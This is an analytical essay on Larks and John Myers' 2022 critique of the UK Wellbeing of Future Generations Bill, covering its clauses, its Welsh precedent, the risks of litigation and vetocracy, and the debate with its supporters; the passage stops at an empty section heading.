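# Larks and John Myers's Critique of the UK Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill (2022)

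## The Bill, its supporters and the post

Larks and Myers (2022) argued in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* that a bill then before the UK Parliament could harm both the future people its sponsors wanted to protect and people alive today. They published the post on 9 March 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill would have given British public bodies a wide range of planning, reporting and assessment duties. Some effective altruists supported it, and its aims fit well with longtermism, the view that people today should do much more to protect the interests of future generations.

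Larks and Myers also wanted government to look further ahead, but they objected to the Bill's text. They thought it had good intentions but no plausible theory of change, meaning an account of how an action should lead to its intended result. They expected its vague duties to contribute to vetocracy, a system in which so many parties can block a decision that useful projects stall. They also feared that better-off voters would capture the new institutions, and they complained that the operative clauses contain no mention of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. They preferred reform sector by sector. For extreme risks, they pointed to the "three lines of defence" model, in which some units are responsible for particular risks, a central office oversees those units, and an independent body checks both.

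Larks is the forum name of a writer who has produced a long yearly review of AI safety research and the organisations that do it. John Myers campaigns for more housebuilding in Britain, which may explain why so much of the post concerns blocked construction. In the comments, Myers estimated that the bad design of the British planning system has probably cut welfare per head by at least 10%. The post's suggested reforms include street votes, which would let the residents of a street vote to allow more building on it. Myers had also helped to design a bill of the kind that the post criticises, and a minister reportedly called that bill "cracking".

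The post won no prize. The Forum's later contest for criticism and red-teaming (deliberately building the strongest reasonable case against a plan to find its weak points) accepted only work from 25 March 2022 onwards, 16 days after the post appeared (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022, *Announcing a contest*), and the published list of winners does not include it.

### From Wales to Westminster

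The Bill's sponsor was John Bird, who founded the Big Issue magazine and has been a crossbench peer (a member of the House of Lords who belongs to no party group) since 2015. Bird told the Lords in February 2022 that the Bill had started "very much as an imitation" of a Welsh law, the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. Bird gave a second motive in the same speech, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2022): he had entered the House to prevent poverty, not to make the poor slightly more comfortable.

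The Welsh Act requires public bodies in Wales to set objectives that serve national well-being goals and to pursue them with future people's needs in mind. It covered 44 bodies when the barrister Thomas (2020) described it in *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*. A Commissioner can review what a body does and make recommendations, but the Act has no legal mechanism for enforcing its duties.

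Bird's proposal was a private member's bill, which is one introduced by an individual peer or MP rather than the government. Such bills must go through the same procedures as any other public bill, according to UK Parliament's *Lords debates Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*. In each House, these are a formal first reading, a second reading on the general principle, a committee stage for line-by-line examination, a report stage and a third reading. Few private members' bills complete every stage, mainly because the government controls the parliamentary timetable. In the comments under Larks and Myers' post, a civil servant who works on legislation also confirmed that the government's specialist lawyers do not help draft these bills unless ministers support them, which is rare.

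The Bill went through several versions. The Green peer Jenny Jones introduced the first on Bird's behalf on 21 October 2019. A general election ended that session, and Bird reintroduced the Bill in January 2020, as Big Issue's *Lord Bird has reintroduced his Future Generations Bill* reported. The January version, according to UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, would have created a single Commissioner and required companies to consider their effect on the nation's wellbeing. In March the Green MP Caroline Lucas brought a version to the Commons. The October text had defined the wellbeing goals in the bill, whereas Lucas's version, Thomas noted, left them to a public consultation and a citizens' assembly.

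The pandemic stopped that attempt. Bird introduced a third on 20 May 2021, this time with priority for debating time because his name had come up early in the Lords ballot for such bills. By then the bill had lost the duty on companies and the citizens' assembly, and a Commission had replaced the Commissioner. The post criticises this version. In June the Conservative MP Simon Fell presented a bill with the same long title to the Commons, listed by UK Parliament as the *Wellbeing of Future Generations (No. 2) Bill*. Big Issue, the magazine Bird founded, followed the campaign closely.

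The Lords held their second reading debate on 25 June 2021. Lord Mackay of Clashfern, a Conservative who supported the Bill, said he had not quite grasped how it would have anyone plan for the unexpected, and asked the House to consider its system carefully in committee. Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Lord Bird contributions to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* records that the Lords instead discharged the order of commitment on 10 November, which dispenses with the committee stage. They gave the Bill its third reading on 4 February 2022, and it reached the Commons four days later, where Fell sponsored it. Larks and Myers went through the wording a month later, doing work that the Lords had skipped.

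The session ended that spring and the Bill lapsed. Bird introduced it again on 8 July 2022, with the same long title and, judging by the published contents list, the same clauses. UK Parliament last updated its record of that version on 31 October 2023, when the text was still as introduced. The record does not show whether anyone has tabled a successor in a later session.

Ministers did not support the proposals. Lord True of the Cabinet Office answered for the government in March 2020. Lord Whitty, a Labour supporter of the Bill, recalled True's objection that it meant "another quango, another parliamentary committee and another tick box", in remarks reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021). (A quango is a public body to which government has given some of its power while keeping part of the control or the funding.) Whitty disagreed with True,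 so his paraphrase is weak evidence of the government's full case, though Larks and Myers make several of the same complaints. The government's opposition is also weak evidence about the Bill's merits. Haydn Belfield, a supporter who replied to the post, pointed out that governments of all parties routinely oppose private members' bills, especially those that start in the Lords. Bird said that certain departments were very much in favour of the idea and that others would find it difficult.

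### What the Bill would have required

The text in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* has 44 clauses, most of which depend on the future generations principle in clause 3. A public body follows the principle if it seeks to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The phrase was already familiar from a 1987 United Nations definition of sustainable development. The Bill puts the principle into practice through the following provisions.

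- The Secretary of State would set national wellbeing goals after a public consultation, the "national conversation", with a particular focus on children and young people. The Bill names no goals of its own. A fresh consultation would review them every five years.
- Every public body would have to carry out sustainable development, publish objectives designed to maximise its contribution to each goal, and meet those objectives. Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, adds that private companies count as public bodies so far as they carry out public functions.
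- A body that proposed a change in spending, taxation or policy would publish a future generations impact assessment, a document setting out how the proposal would affect its objectives and future people over at least 25 years. If the assessment found harm to the objectives, the body would have to state how it meant to mitigate it. It could instead publish its reasons for thinking that no assessment was necessary, and changes made for defence or national security would need neither.
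- Each body would report how much of its draft budget was preventative spending, the Bill's category for public money spent on averting or containing harms to present and future people. The category has three tiers, which run from preventing a problem, through stopping an existing one from getting worse, to managing its effects. A body whose preventative share had not grown would have to explain why.
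- Within a year of each general election the Secretary of State would publish a futures and forecasting report, with an assessment of risks for at least the next 25 years and each department's plans for dealing with them. According to Bird's notes, the government's existing National Risk Register looked only two years ahead.
- The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, could examine whether bodies had followed the principle in setting and pursuing their objectives, and would report to Parliament every five years. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, would assess progress towards national milestones.
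- A joint committee of six peers and six MPs would examine any bill it chose for its long-term effects and propose amendments.
- The Prime Minister would appoint a Future Generations Commission, with Parliament's approval, to advise and review public bodies. A body would have to take all reasonable steps to follow the Commission's recommendations, unless it had good reason not to or decided on another course, and it would have to publish its reasons.

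The Bill went well beyond its Welsh model in how its duties could be enforced in court. If the Commission investigated a body and concluded that it had failed in its duties, the Commission could apply for an order from the High Court, or the equivalent court in Scotland or Northern Ireland. Anyone else could also bring a case. Thomas, writing about the 2020 version, observed that it put no particular limits on who could sue and gave them a year to do so, compared with three months for ordinary judicial review (a court's check on whether a public body has acted lawfully). A court could grant any remedy it thought just and could impose a fine payable to the Commission.

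Some supporters thought the court powers were the best part of the Bill. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, who had chaired the Commission on Justice in Wales, told the Lords that the duties in the Welsh Act might be too unspecific to enforce and that Wales had no proper machinery for enforcing them. He welcomed the Bill because he thought it fixed both problems. The same powers alarmed Larks and Myers. They argued that judges are badly equipped to quantify long-term risks and trade-offs, and tend to ask only whether a body followed the right process or reached a decision that was at all reasonable. They accepted that the Bill gave the courts more room to intervene than the Welsh Act does, but doubted that courts should have the last word on such decisions.

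### How far it was an effective altruist bill

Larks and Myers heard conflicting accounts of the Bill's origins. Many outsiders they spoke to saw it as an "EA Bill" that would not have existed without effective altruists and that reflected on the movement's competence in policy. Effective altruists closer to the campaign played down their role, and many of them indicated that they shared the post's concerns. Larks and Myers wrote that it "seems possible" that effective altruists had drafted or strongly influenced the first version and had less influence later, while still supporting the Bill in public or avoiding public criticism of it.

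Belfield replied that this "isn't an EA Bill". Lord Bird and his office led it, a campaign called Today for Tomorrow supported it, and the idea built mostly on the Welsh Commissioner. Belfield roughly estimated that three or four of about 100 supporting institutions could plausibly be called effective altruist. He thought effective altruists might like the Bill's general nudge to politicians to think about future people, through committees, commissioners and longer risk registers, with the substance left to whoever was in office.

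The most detailed account comes from Sam Hilton, who writes on the forum as weeatquince and had worked on drafting regulations in government. Hilton claimed to be the main person from the effective altruism community working on the campaign, with some influence over the Bill but not control of it. Bird's campaign staff did most of the drafting. They adapted the Welsh law, often looking in other bills for passages to copy. Hilton's biggest contribution was the section on risks. The Bill does not use the words "existential risk" because, according to Hilton, staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre with links to effective altruism, advised writing "global risks" instead. The drafts are consistent with this. In Thomas's summary of the March 2020 version, ministers report on "emerging and existential threats", while the 2021 text refers instead to global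 risks and "high-impact, low-probability" ones.

Hilton and Belfield were both defending a campaign they had supported, and there is little independent evidence for either the count or the recollection. Still, some of what Hilton said fits badly with the idea of an effective altruist bill. Hilton would have removed the role of the courts and thought the draft had too many overseers, yet both stayed in. In his speech, Bird credited the Welsh Act and his wish to prevent poverty. He thanked the all-party parliamentary group for future generations, an informal group of MPs and peers interested in the subject, but did not mention effective altruism. The Bill's support in Parliament, which Hilton put at more than 70 MPs and 40 peers, also extended far beyond the movement.

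The Bill is probably best described as a Welsh idea that a peer's office adapted for the whole of the UK, with help from at least one effective altruist and public support from a handful of sympathetic organisations. Effective altruists were less involved than the outsiders supposed, but more than Belfield's three or four in 100 suggests. That figure counts supporting institutions rather than people who worked on the text, and Hilton was largely responsible for the clause on long-term risks, one of the few that Larks and Myers thought useful.

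## How the legal duties could block useful projects

Larks and Myers' main objection was that the Bill would make some projects cost more and stop others from starting, because it would give public bodies duties whose limits nobody could state with confidence. Officials would have to guess what the duties required, and builders and investors would have to guess what officials would decide. People who opposed a project could use the uncertainty against it by going to court or threatening to, so officials would protect themselves with more paperwork. Larks and Myers thought earlier well-meant rules had worked this way, citing environmental impact assessments, the California Environmental Quality Act and European protections for some species that are not endangered in the UK.

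Larks and Myers did not estimate how much the Bill would add to the problem, and Hilton saw no evidence that vague wording would block anything in this case. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the Bill's text and what happened in Wales.

### What the future generations principle would forbid

Under clause 3, a public body follows the principle if it "seeks to ensure that the needs of the present are met without compromising" future generations' ability to meet theirs. Larks and Myers questioned whether this lets a body weigh losses against gains, because "without compromising" seemed to them to imply an absolute test. On one interpretation, a body could not reduce one future ability slightly even to improve the others a great deal.

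An invented example shows why the answer matters. Suppose officials could score every effect on a single scale. Project A gives people today 30 units of benefit. It gives future people 50 units through transport but takes 5 from them through lost habitat. Project B gives people today 100 units and takes 5 from future people.

| Reading of the principle | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh all gains and losses together | Passes (+75) | Passes (+95) |
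| The future must not lose overall | Passes (+45) | Fails (−5) |
| No future ability may fall | Fails (habitat −5) | Fails (−5) |

Project B does the most good in total, yet it fails two of the three tests. Larks and Myers would let it pass. They argued that people should be as happy to impose a very small loss on the future for a large gain today as to accept a small loss today for a large gain in the future. Some readers will disagree, since future people cannot consent to the loss. But the strictest reading would also forbid Project A, which would leave future people 45 units better off overall. Nearly all construction damages something, so a body that followed this reading could build very little.

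The words "seeks to ensure" soften the test somewhat, because a body that tried to avoid harm and failed would probably still comply. This helps with harms that nobody foresaw, but much less when officials know that a road will destroy habitat, because they can hardly claim to be seeking an outcome that their own decision rules out.

Other clauses give stronger support to a mild reading. Under clause 7 of the text published by UK Parliament, bodies must take account of the importance of "balancing short-term needs" with long-term ones, and of cases where a step towards one objective harms another. An adverse impact assessment under clause 11 would not stop a proposal. A court that read the Bill as a whole would probably allow some weighing. But clause 7 does not define the principle, so the doubt Larks and Myers raised is reasonable.

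Clause 6, which Larks and Myers did not discuss in detail, may be stricter in practice because it requires a body to meet its wellbeing objectives. The equivalent duty in the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* is only to take "all reasonable steps" to meet them. Under the Bill, a body that took all such steps and still missed an objective could be in breach.

Hilton admitted that the definition in clause 3 is hard to work with, but defended flexible wording in general. Legislators sometimes use vague language deliberately so that a law can adapt, and Hilton gave the UK's general anti-abuse rule on tax as an example. Clause 15 would also require the Secretary of State to issue guidance, which ministers could change without new legislation. Ministers could use it to make clear that officials may weigh losses against gains, which would remove much of the guesswork. The guidance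 would help less in a lawsuit, because judges decide for themselves what a statute means. The Bill sets no date for a review of how the law is working, which Hilton called "a genuine problem".

### Who could go to court

The ambiguity matters more because people could sue over it. The Bill's right to sue covers breaches of clause 6, which includes the duty to carry out sustainable development. Clause 2 defines that term partly by the future generations principle, so a judge would have to decide what the principle means.

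The right to sue also applies when a body "proposes to act", so opponents could challenge a project before work began. A court could extend the one-year time limit if it thought that fair. Opponents could ask the Commission to investigate instead, but a court could not treat the Commission's findings as conclusive, so both sides might have to argue the case again. A developer could face many months of uncertainty even if every claim failed.

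Hilton, who would have dropped the court powers too, counted five kinds of oversight in the Bill and thought that so many could lead to vetocracy, where too many people or bodies can block a decision.

The two sides differed more over how much obstruction is acceptable. Hilton drew on an essay about vetocracy by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. As Hilton read it, giving a voice to any neglected group creates another way to obstruct change, but history suggests that doing so is usually worthwhile. Hilton therefore judged the Bill by whether it kept the burden low, and gave it three and a half stars out of five. Hilton credited its regular reviews of goals and optional procedures, but marked it down for having too many strong overseers. Hilton also accepted that the burden might fall on the people Myers' housing campaign tries to help, who are often a country's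 poorest.

Myers thought some such mechanisms need not add red tape and could give future people a voice in favour of change, much as street votes let residents approve new building. That seems right in principle, but the Bill contains little of the kind. Its court powers let people complain that a body has done too little for the future. This could include failing to build a railway, but it is easier to sue over a definite proposal than over a project nobody has designed.

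### Impact assessments, infrastructure and procurement

Larks and Myers thought politics was the main constraint on British infrastructure. Politicians are reluctant to look past the next election, and neighbours resist development that affects them. They argued that the Bill would solve neither problem and might give objectors "additional ammunition". Hilton weakly agreed, but thought the Bill could also help to get things built. Its core was partly modelled on the Infrastructure and Projects Authority and the National Infrastructure Commission, which Hilton credited with getting more infrastructure built. If a government's long-term goals included new infrastructure, the duties would push public bodies towards it.

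Even a project that survived would face extra procedure, which Larks and Myers expected to raise costs and reduce investment. Hilton replied that most of the red tape was optional, since departments "can just not do" the impact assessments as long as they explain why.

The text of clause 11 partly supports this. A body that skips an assessment must give reasons "for concluding that it does not need to" carry one out, so it does not have a free choice. A shortage of staff or time might not be a good enough reason. The clause sets no test for when an assessment is unnecessary. The special right to sue does not extend to clause 11, but an opponent could probably still challenge a thin explanation through ordinary judicial review, so cautious lawyers might well advise a department to do the assessment anyway. Bodies also cannot opt out of the annual reports on their progress and preventative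 spending, so "most" is too generous.

Larks and Myers also worried about procurement, the process by which government buys goods and services. They wrote that officials already produce a lot of documentation to guard against judicial review, even when it doesn't improve the decision. This favours large firms that know the system, and established methods that officials know to be legally safe. Early in the covid pandemic, procurement rules made it harder to buy protective equipment and delayed funding for Our World in Data, a research organisation that was providing pandemic data. They argued that more duties of this kind could slow a future government's response to a new danger and so increase existential risk.

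Hilton thought this a very small risk, because only the impact assessments affected procurement. The Bill's history gives Hilton some support. According to UK Parliament's record of the Lords' proceedings, the long title of the January 2020 version covered action "through public services contracts", words that the 2021 title does not contain. An order for more masks under an existing policy and budget might also not count as a change in spending. However, the exemption for defence and national security would not help a health department that changed its spending in a pandemic. Writing a short explanation instead of an assessment would take little time if officials trusted it to survive a challenge, but Larks and Myers argued that they often do not.

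### The Welsh courts

The Welsh Act is the closest thing to a test of these duties. Larks and Myers wrote accurately that the courts had refused to intervene under it, but the best-known example is a single ruling early in a case. When Neath Port Talbot council decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School, opponents argued that the decision breached the Act. A judge refused them permission for a judicial review after an oral hearing, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Court refuses permission for challenge to decision by Welsh council*.

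The judge, Mrs Justice Lambert, ruled in March 2019 that the Act arguably only set a high-level duty that was "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* also quoted her view that judicial review was not the right way to enforce such a duty. She said the closure was in any case consistent with the council's published objectives. The campaigners' barrister called the Act "virtually useless". Sophie Howe, then the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, noted that a ruling at such an early stage would not set a precedent.

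The duty did not stop the council from going ahead in this case, because the judge thought it too vague for the parents to enforce. But the Bill would have given people an express right to sue, so a judge could not easily have rejected their claims for the same reason. The Welsh experience is therefore a better guide to the version Hilton preferred, without the court powers, than to the text Larks and Myers criticised.

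A more precise duty did stop a project by the same council. Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes plan for new super school* describes how the council lost a case because it had failed to assess the effect of a new school on Welsh-medium education. The council had to address any effect that was a real possibility. The High Court's judgment in *R (RhAG) v. Neath Port Talbot CBC* (2022) mentions the 2015 Act only as background. The case probably supports Larks and Myers' general argument better than the Cymer Afan ruling does, although it came after their post. It also suggests that a specific duty to assess effects can obstruct a project more than a vague duty to respect the future, which makes the opt-out in clause 11 especially important.

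### The M4 relief road

Larks and Myers claimed that the Welsh Act led to the cancellation of the M4 relief road, whose projected benefits were 2.2 times its costs. The new 23 km stretch of motorway south of Newport would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic landscape of drainage channels with protected wildlife.

The 2.2 ratio comes from the Welsh Government's *M4 Corridor around Newport Revised Economic Appraisal Report* (2016), which estimated benefits of £2.12 billion over 60 years and costs of £952 million, both in 2010 prices, for a ratio of 2.23. More than a quarter of the benefits came from wider economic effects, such as higher productivity, which are harder to estimate. Without them, the ratio was 1.62. If traffic grew slowly, the ratio fell to 1.38 with the wider effects and 0.94 without them. Fast growth raised it to 3.64 with them. The monetised effects exclude lost habitat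 and landscape, but they also exclude the benefit of more reliable journeys. So 2.2 was the government's central estimate for the effects it could price, not for the road's full value.

The planning inspector, Bill Wadrup, backed the road after a public inquiry that sat for 83 days. According to BBC News' *M4 relief road*, he found a "compelling case" for it and expected a return of £1.56 for every pound spent. He thought it would affect only 2% of the Levels and would reduce carbon emissions by shortening journeys and easing congestion.

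The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the scheme on 4 June 2019 for two reasons. The cabinet had decided in April that the government could not afford it, given the other demands on its capital budget. Drakeford (2019) added in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* that he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to the Gwent Levels. He stressed that the cabinet had not disputed the inspector's view that the road was good value.

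The Act played a small part in this reasoning. Drakeford discussed it in one paragraph near the end, among several other legal duties, and concluded only that refusing the road would not breach it. He also took into account the government's well-being objectives, which ministers set under the Act, so the Act may have had some influence on how he weighed the environment. But the lack of money alone was enough to stop the road. Drakeford also weighed the road's advantages against its disadvantages, which Larks and Myers feared the Bill might prohibit. He decided against the road on that comparison because he thought the damage to the Levels was worse than the inspector did.

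The Act did give the road's opponents grounds to oppose it. In *Summary Proof of Evidence of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*, Howe (2017) told the inquiry that the road was not in the best interests of future generations and that there were better uses for £1 billion. After an objector alleged that the government had misinterpreted the Act, Howe (2017) wrote to the inspector that September to explain how to apply it. Meanwhile, the government was promoting the road as a "sustainable, long-term solution", a phrase that appears in Transport Network's *M4 relief road 'worth double its price tag'*. When Drakeford rejected the road, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed the decision and called the route a short-term, 20th-century solution.

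The dispute continued after the road was cancelled. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) reported that Howe had arranged to meet the government about fundamental differences in how they interpreted the law. Larks and Myers were right that such duties can be unclear, since a government and the guardian it had appointed could not agree on what the Act meant for one motorway. They had much less evidence that this lack of clarity stopped the motorway from being built.

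### Other roads and later reviews

The post's claim that Wales then halted "all road investment" is overstated. In June 2021, two years after the M4 decision, the Welsh Government froze new road schemes while a panel reviewed them, but work continued on schemes already under construction. When the panel's report came out in February 2023, ministers dropped or reconsidered most of the schemes and let others go ahead. Their main stated aims were to cut carbon emissions and shift journeys away from cars.

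The Act may have contributed indirectly. Wales rewrote its guidance on appraising transport projects in 2017 to reflect the Act, as NEF Consulting's *Alternative Transport Options for South Wales* (2018) explains, though the M4 route came from an earlier appraisal, which finished in 2014 under the old guidance. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) credits the Act with helping to drive "ambitious transport policies". The Commissioner has an interest in showing that the Act works, but this claim gives some support to Larks and Myers, who would count fewer roads as a drawback. The Act's influence is hard to separate from that of climate targets, which could have led the same ministers to the same policy.

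Critics in Wales have mostly complained that the Act is too weak. Ten years after it passed, the equality committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, took evidence on how it was working. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member and former counsel general (the Welsh Government's chief legal adviser), warned of a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. Witnesses also told the committee that the Act lacks teeth and has a laughable budget. Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?*, accept that the Act has difficulties but see more legal value in it than critics who call it merely aspirational. Antoniw's warning fits Larks and Myers' prediction of paperwork with little benefit better than their prediction of blocked projects, though the Welsh Act never had the court powers that worried them most.

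## Whether ordering government to plan ahead would work

The Bill's main idea is that a law can make a short-sighted government plan ahead, and clearer definitions and weaker court powers would not change that. Larks and Myers saw no plausible theory of change behind this idea. Hilton replied that there was a clear one, admitted that nobody had published it, and set it out in a comment under the post.

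### Hilton's theory of change

The argument has five steps.

1. The British government has no single long-term plan. Some areas, such as health and foreign policy, have plans of about ten years, but many have none.
2. Long-term planning has a few key features: a distant goal, nearer objectives that lead towards it, work on those objectives, and a way of tracking progress.
3. Politically neutral oversight helps a great deal. Hilton based this on what senior policy experts said about bodies that seem to plan well, including the Climate Change Committee and the Bank of England.
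4. A law can require all of this. Under the Bill, ministers would set national goals after a consultation, public bodies would set objectives, milestones would track progress, and outsiders would keep watch.
5. Government then becomes better at planning for the long term.

Hilton had already done some research on the second step for *A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021), published under the forum name weeatquince five months before the post. Hilton found the same pattern in several British plans. The Climate Change Act sets a target of net zero emissions by 2050. The Climate Change Committee recommends limits for five to 15 years ahead, and the government then chooses policies to meet them. Forestry England has an aim with no end date, plans for individual forests that mostly cover ten years, and shorter local plans within those. Targets rarely go beyond 30 years. Plans that cover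 longer periods tend to be adaptive, like the Thames Estuary 2100 flood plan, which the Environment Agency can change as the risk changes. Civil servants also told Hilton that long-term work was hard because ministers had often not asked for it or set any long-term goals. If that is the main obstacle, ordering government to plan could remove it.

In this research, Hilton looked for features that apparently good plans have in common, but bad plans may have them too. Hilton also found good examples easier to spot outside the most politicised subjects, whereas the Bill would cover every public body. In the comments, Hilton agreed that there was no "compelling evidence" that the Bill would work as planned, and called the approach a best guess.

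Larks and Myers doubted the last step because they thought the Bill assumed that ordering government to do something produces the thing itself "rather than a mere symbolic representation of that thing". A department could publish objectives, report on them every year and go on making decisions as before. They also said they knew of a department that was too dysfunctional to carry out clear instructions for a popular policy, even though success would have helped its own ministers. The example is confidential, so nobody else can check it. But Hilton's steps do cover whether anyone has told officials to plan much more than whether officials are able to.

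### Consultation, the Commission and preventative spending

Everything in the Bill follows from the wellbeing goals, so it matters who shapes them. Larks and Myers expected better-off people to dominate the national conversation, as they tend to dominate other public debates about welfare, and to neglect poverty, housing and pollution. They thought catastrophic risks would also get little attention. They also doubted that ministers would learn much from the conversation. People can easily say what they would like to improve, but it is harder to decide what to give up for it, and single-issue polls are a poor way to find out.

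The text published by UK Parliament makes it somewhat harder for a vocal group to write the goals. The consultation must engage communities across the population, and the Secretary of State sets the goals in regulations that both Houses have to approve. But this leaves the goals to the politicians whose short-term incentives the Bill is meant to correct. Hilton called the worry about capture tangential, because the Bill provides a framework without taking a position on what the goals should be. This doesn't answer the objection. Public bodies would have to maximise their contribution to each goal, so the better the framework worked, the more damage bad goals would do. Hilton also said that Bird's team, after consulting politicians on the right, had left out an idea that might have helped, which was to use focus groups to learn which trade-offs people would accept.

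Larks and Myers feared that the same groups would capture the Future Generations Commission, and wrote that the Bill seemed to have no mechanism to prevent this, but it has several. Both Houses would have to approve the Commission's members after committee hearings. Members would serve for seven years, could not sit in Parliament or on a local council, and would have to declare their interests and stay out of matters that affected them. A citizens' panel of at least 50 people, chosen to reflect the UK population, would advise the Commission, and a third of the panel would change every six months.

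These rules would keep out serving politicians and people with a financial stake, but would do less to stop the Commission from gradually adopting the priorities of whoever lobbied it most. The Secretary of State would also set its funding and have to approve its staff numbers. Larks and Myers predicted that people in power would try to subvert an institution that criticised them, and control of the budget would give ministers an easy way to do it.

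The reports on preventative spending are probably the best example of a duty a body could meet without changing anything. Larks and Myers thought the definition of such spending could, on one reading, cover any government spending. It even includes money spent managing a problem when that spending is "unlikely to prevent the issue deteriorating". They cited Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. People judged by a measure look for the easiest way to change it, so it can stop tracking the thing people care about.

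Suppose a health body spends £100 million and labels £20 million of it preventative. It could raise the share to 30% by moving £10 million from treatment to vaccination, which is what the Bill's supporters want. It could also reach 30% by relabelling £10 million of existing spending or by cutting £33 million from other spending.

Fell argued in *Why I'm Introducing a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* that having to justify the categories would force bodies to consider the longer term. Clause 17 requires this justification, which would make crude relabelling harder. Clause 12 also requires national indicators that track progress "against a particular outcome", so the complaint that the Bill counts money instead of results is fair for clause 17 but not for the Bill as a whole. Still, national indicators would not show whether one body's spending had achieved anything, and the Secretary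 of State could revise them at any time after consulting the Commission and other public bodies.

### The 25-year risk report

Larks and Myers saw some value in the risk report in clause 16, but wanted the Bill to mention existential risk explicitly. Hilton had left the term out on the advice of the Cambridge researchers, and believed they wanted to avoid the "existential risks" brand. The term appears in Bird's explanatory notes, which give better preparedness for existential risk as a purpose of the report, but the notes are not part of the Bill.

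The missing words probably matter less than Larks and Myers suggested. Clause 16 covers "high-impact, low-probability risks", and clause 20 would have the Office for Budget Responsibility estimate the likelihood of "total economic collapse". A minister could therefore examine threats to human survival, but one who didn't want to could fill most of the report with floods and power cuts. There is some reason to expect the latter. Larks and Myers quoted a 2018 observation by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that nobody seemed to be considering threats to human survival under the Welsh Act.

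Their point about covid is more damaging. The government's existing risk assessments had a two-year horizon, and a pandemic fell well within it, but they still proved inadequate. A longer horizon alone would not have fixed the problem. Larks and Myers put some of the blame on the short-term political pressure that ministers and departments face when they publish such reports, and the Bill would have left that job with a minister.

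The government has since lengthened its horizon without the Bill. According to its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but still use two years for malicious threats, which change faster. In July 2025 the government also published a Chronic Risks Analysis of slower problems such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called it the UK's first bespoke assessment of medium to long-term challenges. The analysis does part of what clause 16 would have required, but the clause would also have guaranteed a horizon of at least 25 years and a new report after every general election.

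Existential risks still fit badly into this system. The register describes a reasonable worst case for each risk, excluding "highly unlikely extremes", and most routes to human extinction would count as extremes. The latest edition, which BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) dates to 14 July, includes a pandemic in which an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. Officials put its likelihood at 5–25%. The country would survive such a catastrophe. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition would cover scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it.

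### The record of long-term planning

Hilton thought the most important disagreement might be over whether British governments plan well enough for more planning to help. Myers rejected the first step of Hilton's argument. Governments already make many long-term plans, Myers wrote, and they are often extraordinarily bad:

- Since the 1930s, governments have tried to steer jobs away from the most productive parts of the country, which Myers believed had come at an enormous cost to welfare.
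- The land-use planning system tries to forecast how many homes each area will need, but people's movements depend partly on how many homes it allows.
- High Speed 2, a railway that Myers expected to cost many scores of billions of pounds, might not be the best use of the money.

Myers concluded that encouraging governments to make more such plans "could be highly damaging" unless someone chose the subjects very carefully.

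Hilton called this evidence anecdotal and one-sided, and gave an equally long list of areas where long-term planning had gone well or was going well, including flood defence, cyber security, nuclear decommissioning, forestry and sewers. Hilton would want very strong evidence before accepting an argument against fixing a problem, and asked whether Myers would want to stop the government from making long-term plans if it already did so regularly and had a clear way of doing it.

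Myers' cases show that a long-term plan can be worse than no plan, but not that the typical plan does harm. They also lack a comparison, because nobody knows what would have happened to jobs or housing if ministers had thought only about the next election. The housing case may even support Hilton, since Larks and Myers blame much of Britain's failure to build on political short-termism, which the Bill was meant to reduce. High Speed 2 is even weaker evidence, because Myers was predicting that the money would be badly spent.

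Hilton's cases show that British officials can plan decades ahead, but Hilton did not say how to measure success. Hilton counted financial stability as a success, while Myers thought the Bank of England had left the banks with far too much debt and no plausible way to fail without a bailout. Most of Hilton's examples also involve one sector each, often with a concrete task such as protecting London from Thames floods, so they are better evidence for planning in particular sectors than for a duty on every public body. Hilton did mention some general improvements in method, including a government toolkit for thinking about the future, but gave no evidence of their results.

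Myers proposed a trial in which the government could impose the planning duties on a few sectors, or on a random selection of mayors, and compare them with the rest. Hilton also thought local and devolved governments were the right places to test such ideas, and reported that the Scottish Government and a Yorkshire mayor had promised future generations policies. A trial could not measure the effect on people living in 2080, and there are few mayors to compare. But within several years it could show whether the duties had changed budgets, delayed projects or only produced paperwork, which neither list of examples can show. Hilton's demand for strong evidence makes sense when the alternative is to do nothing about short-termism, but it is a much weaker objection to a trial, because a trial would be an attempt to fix the problem.

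### Sector reforms and interest rates

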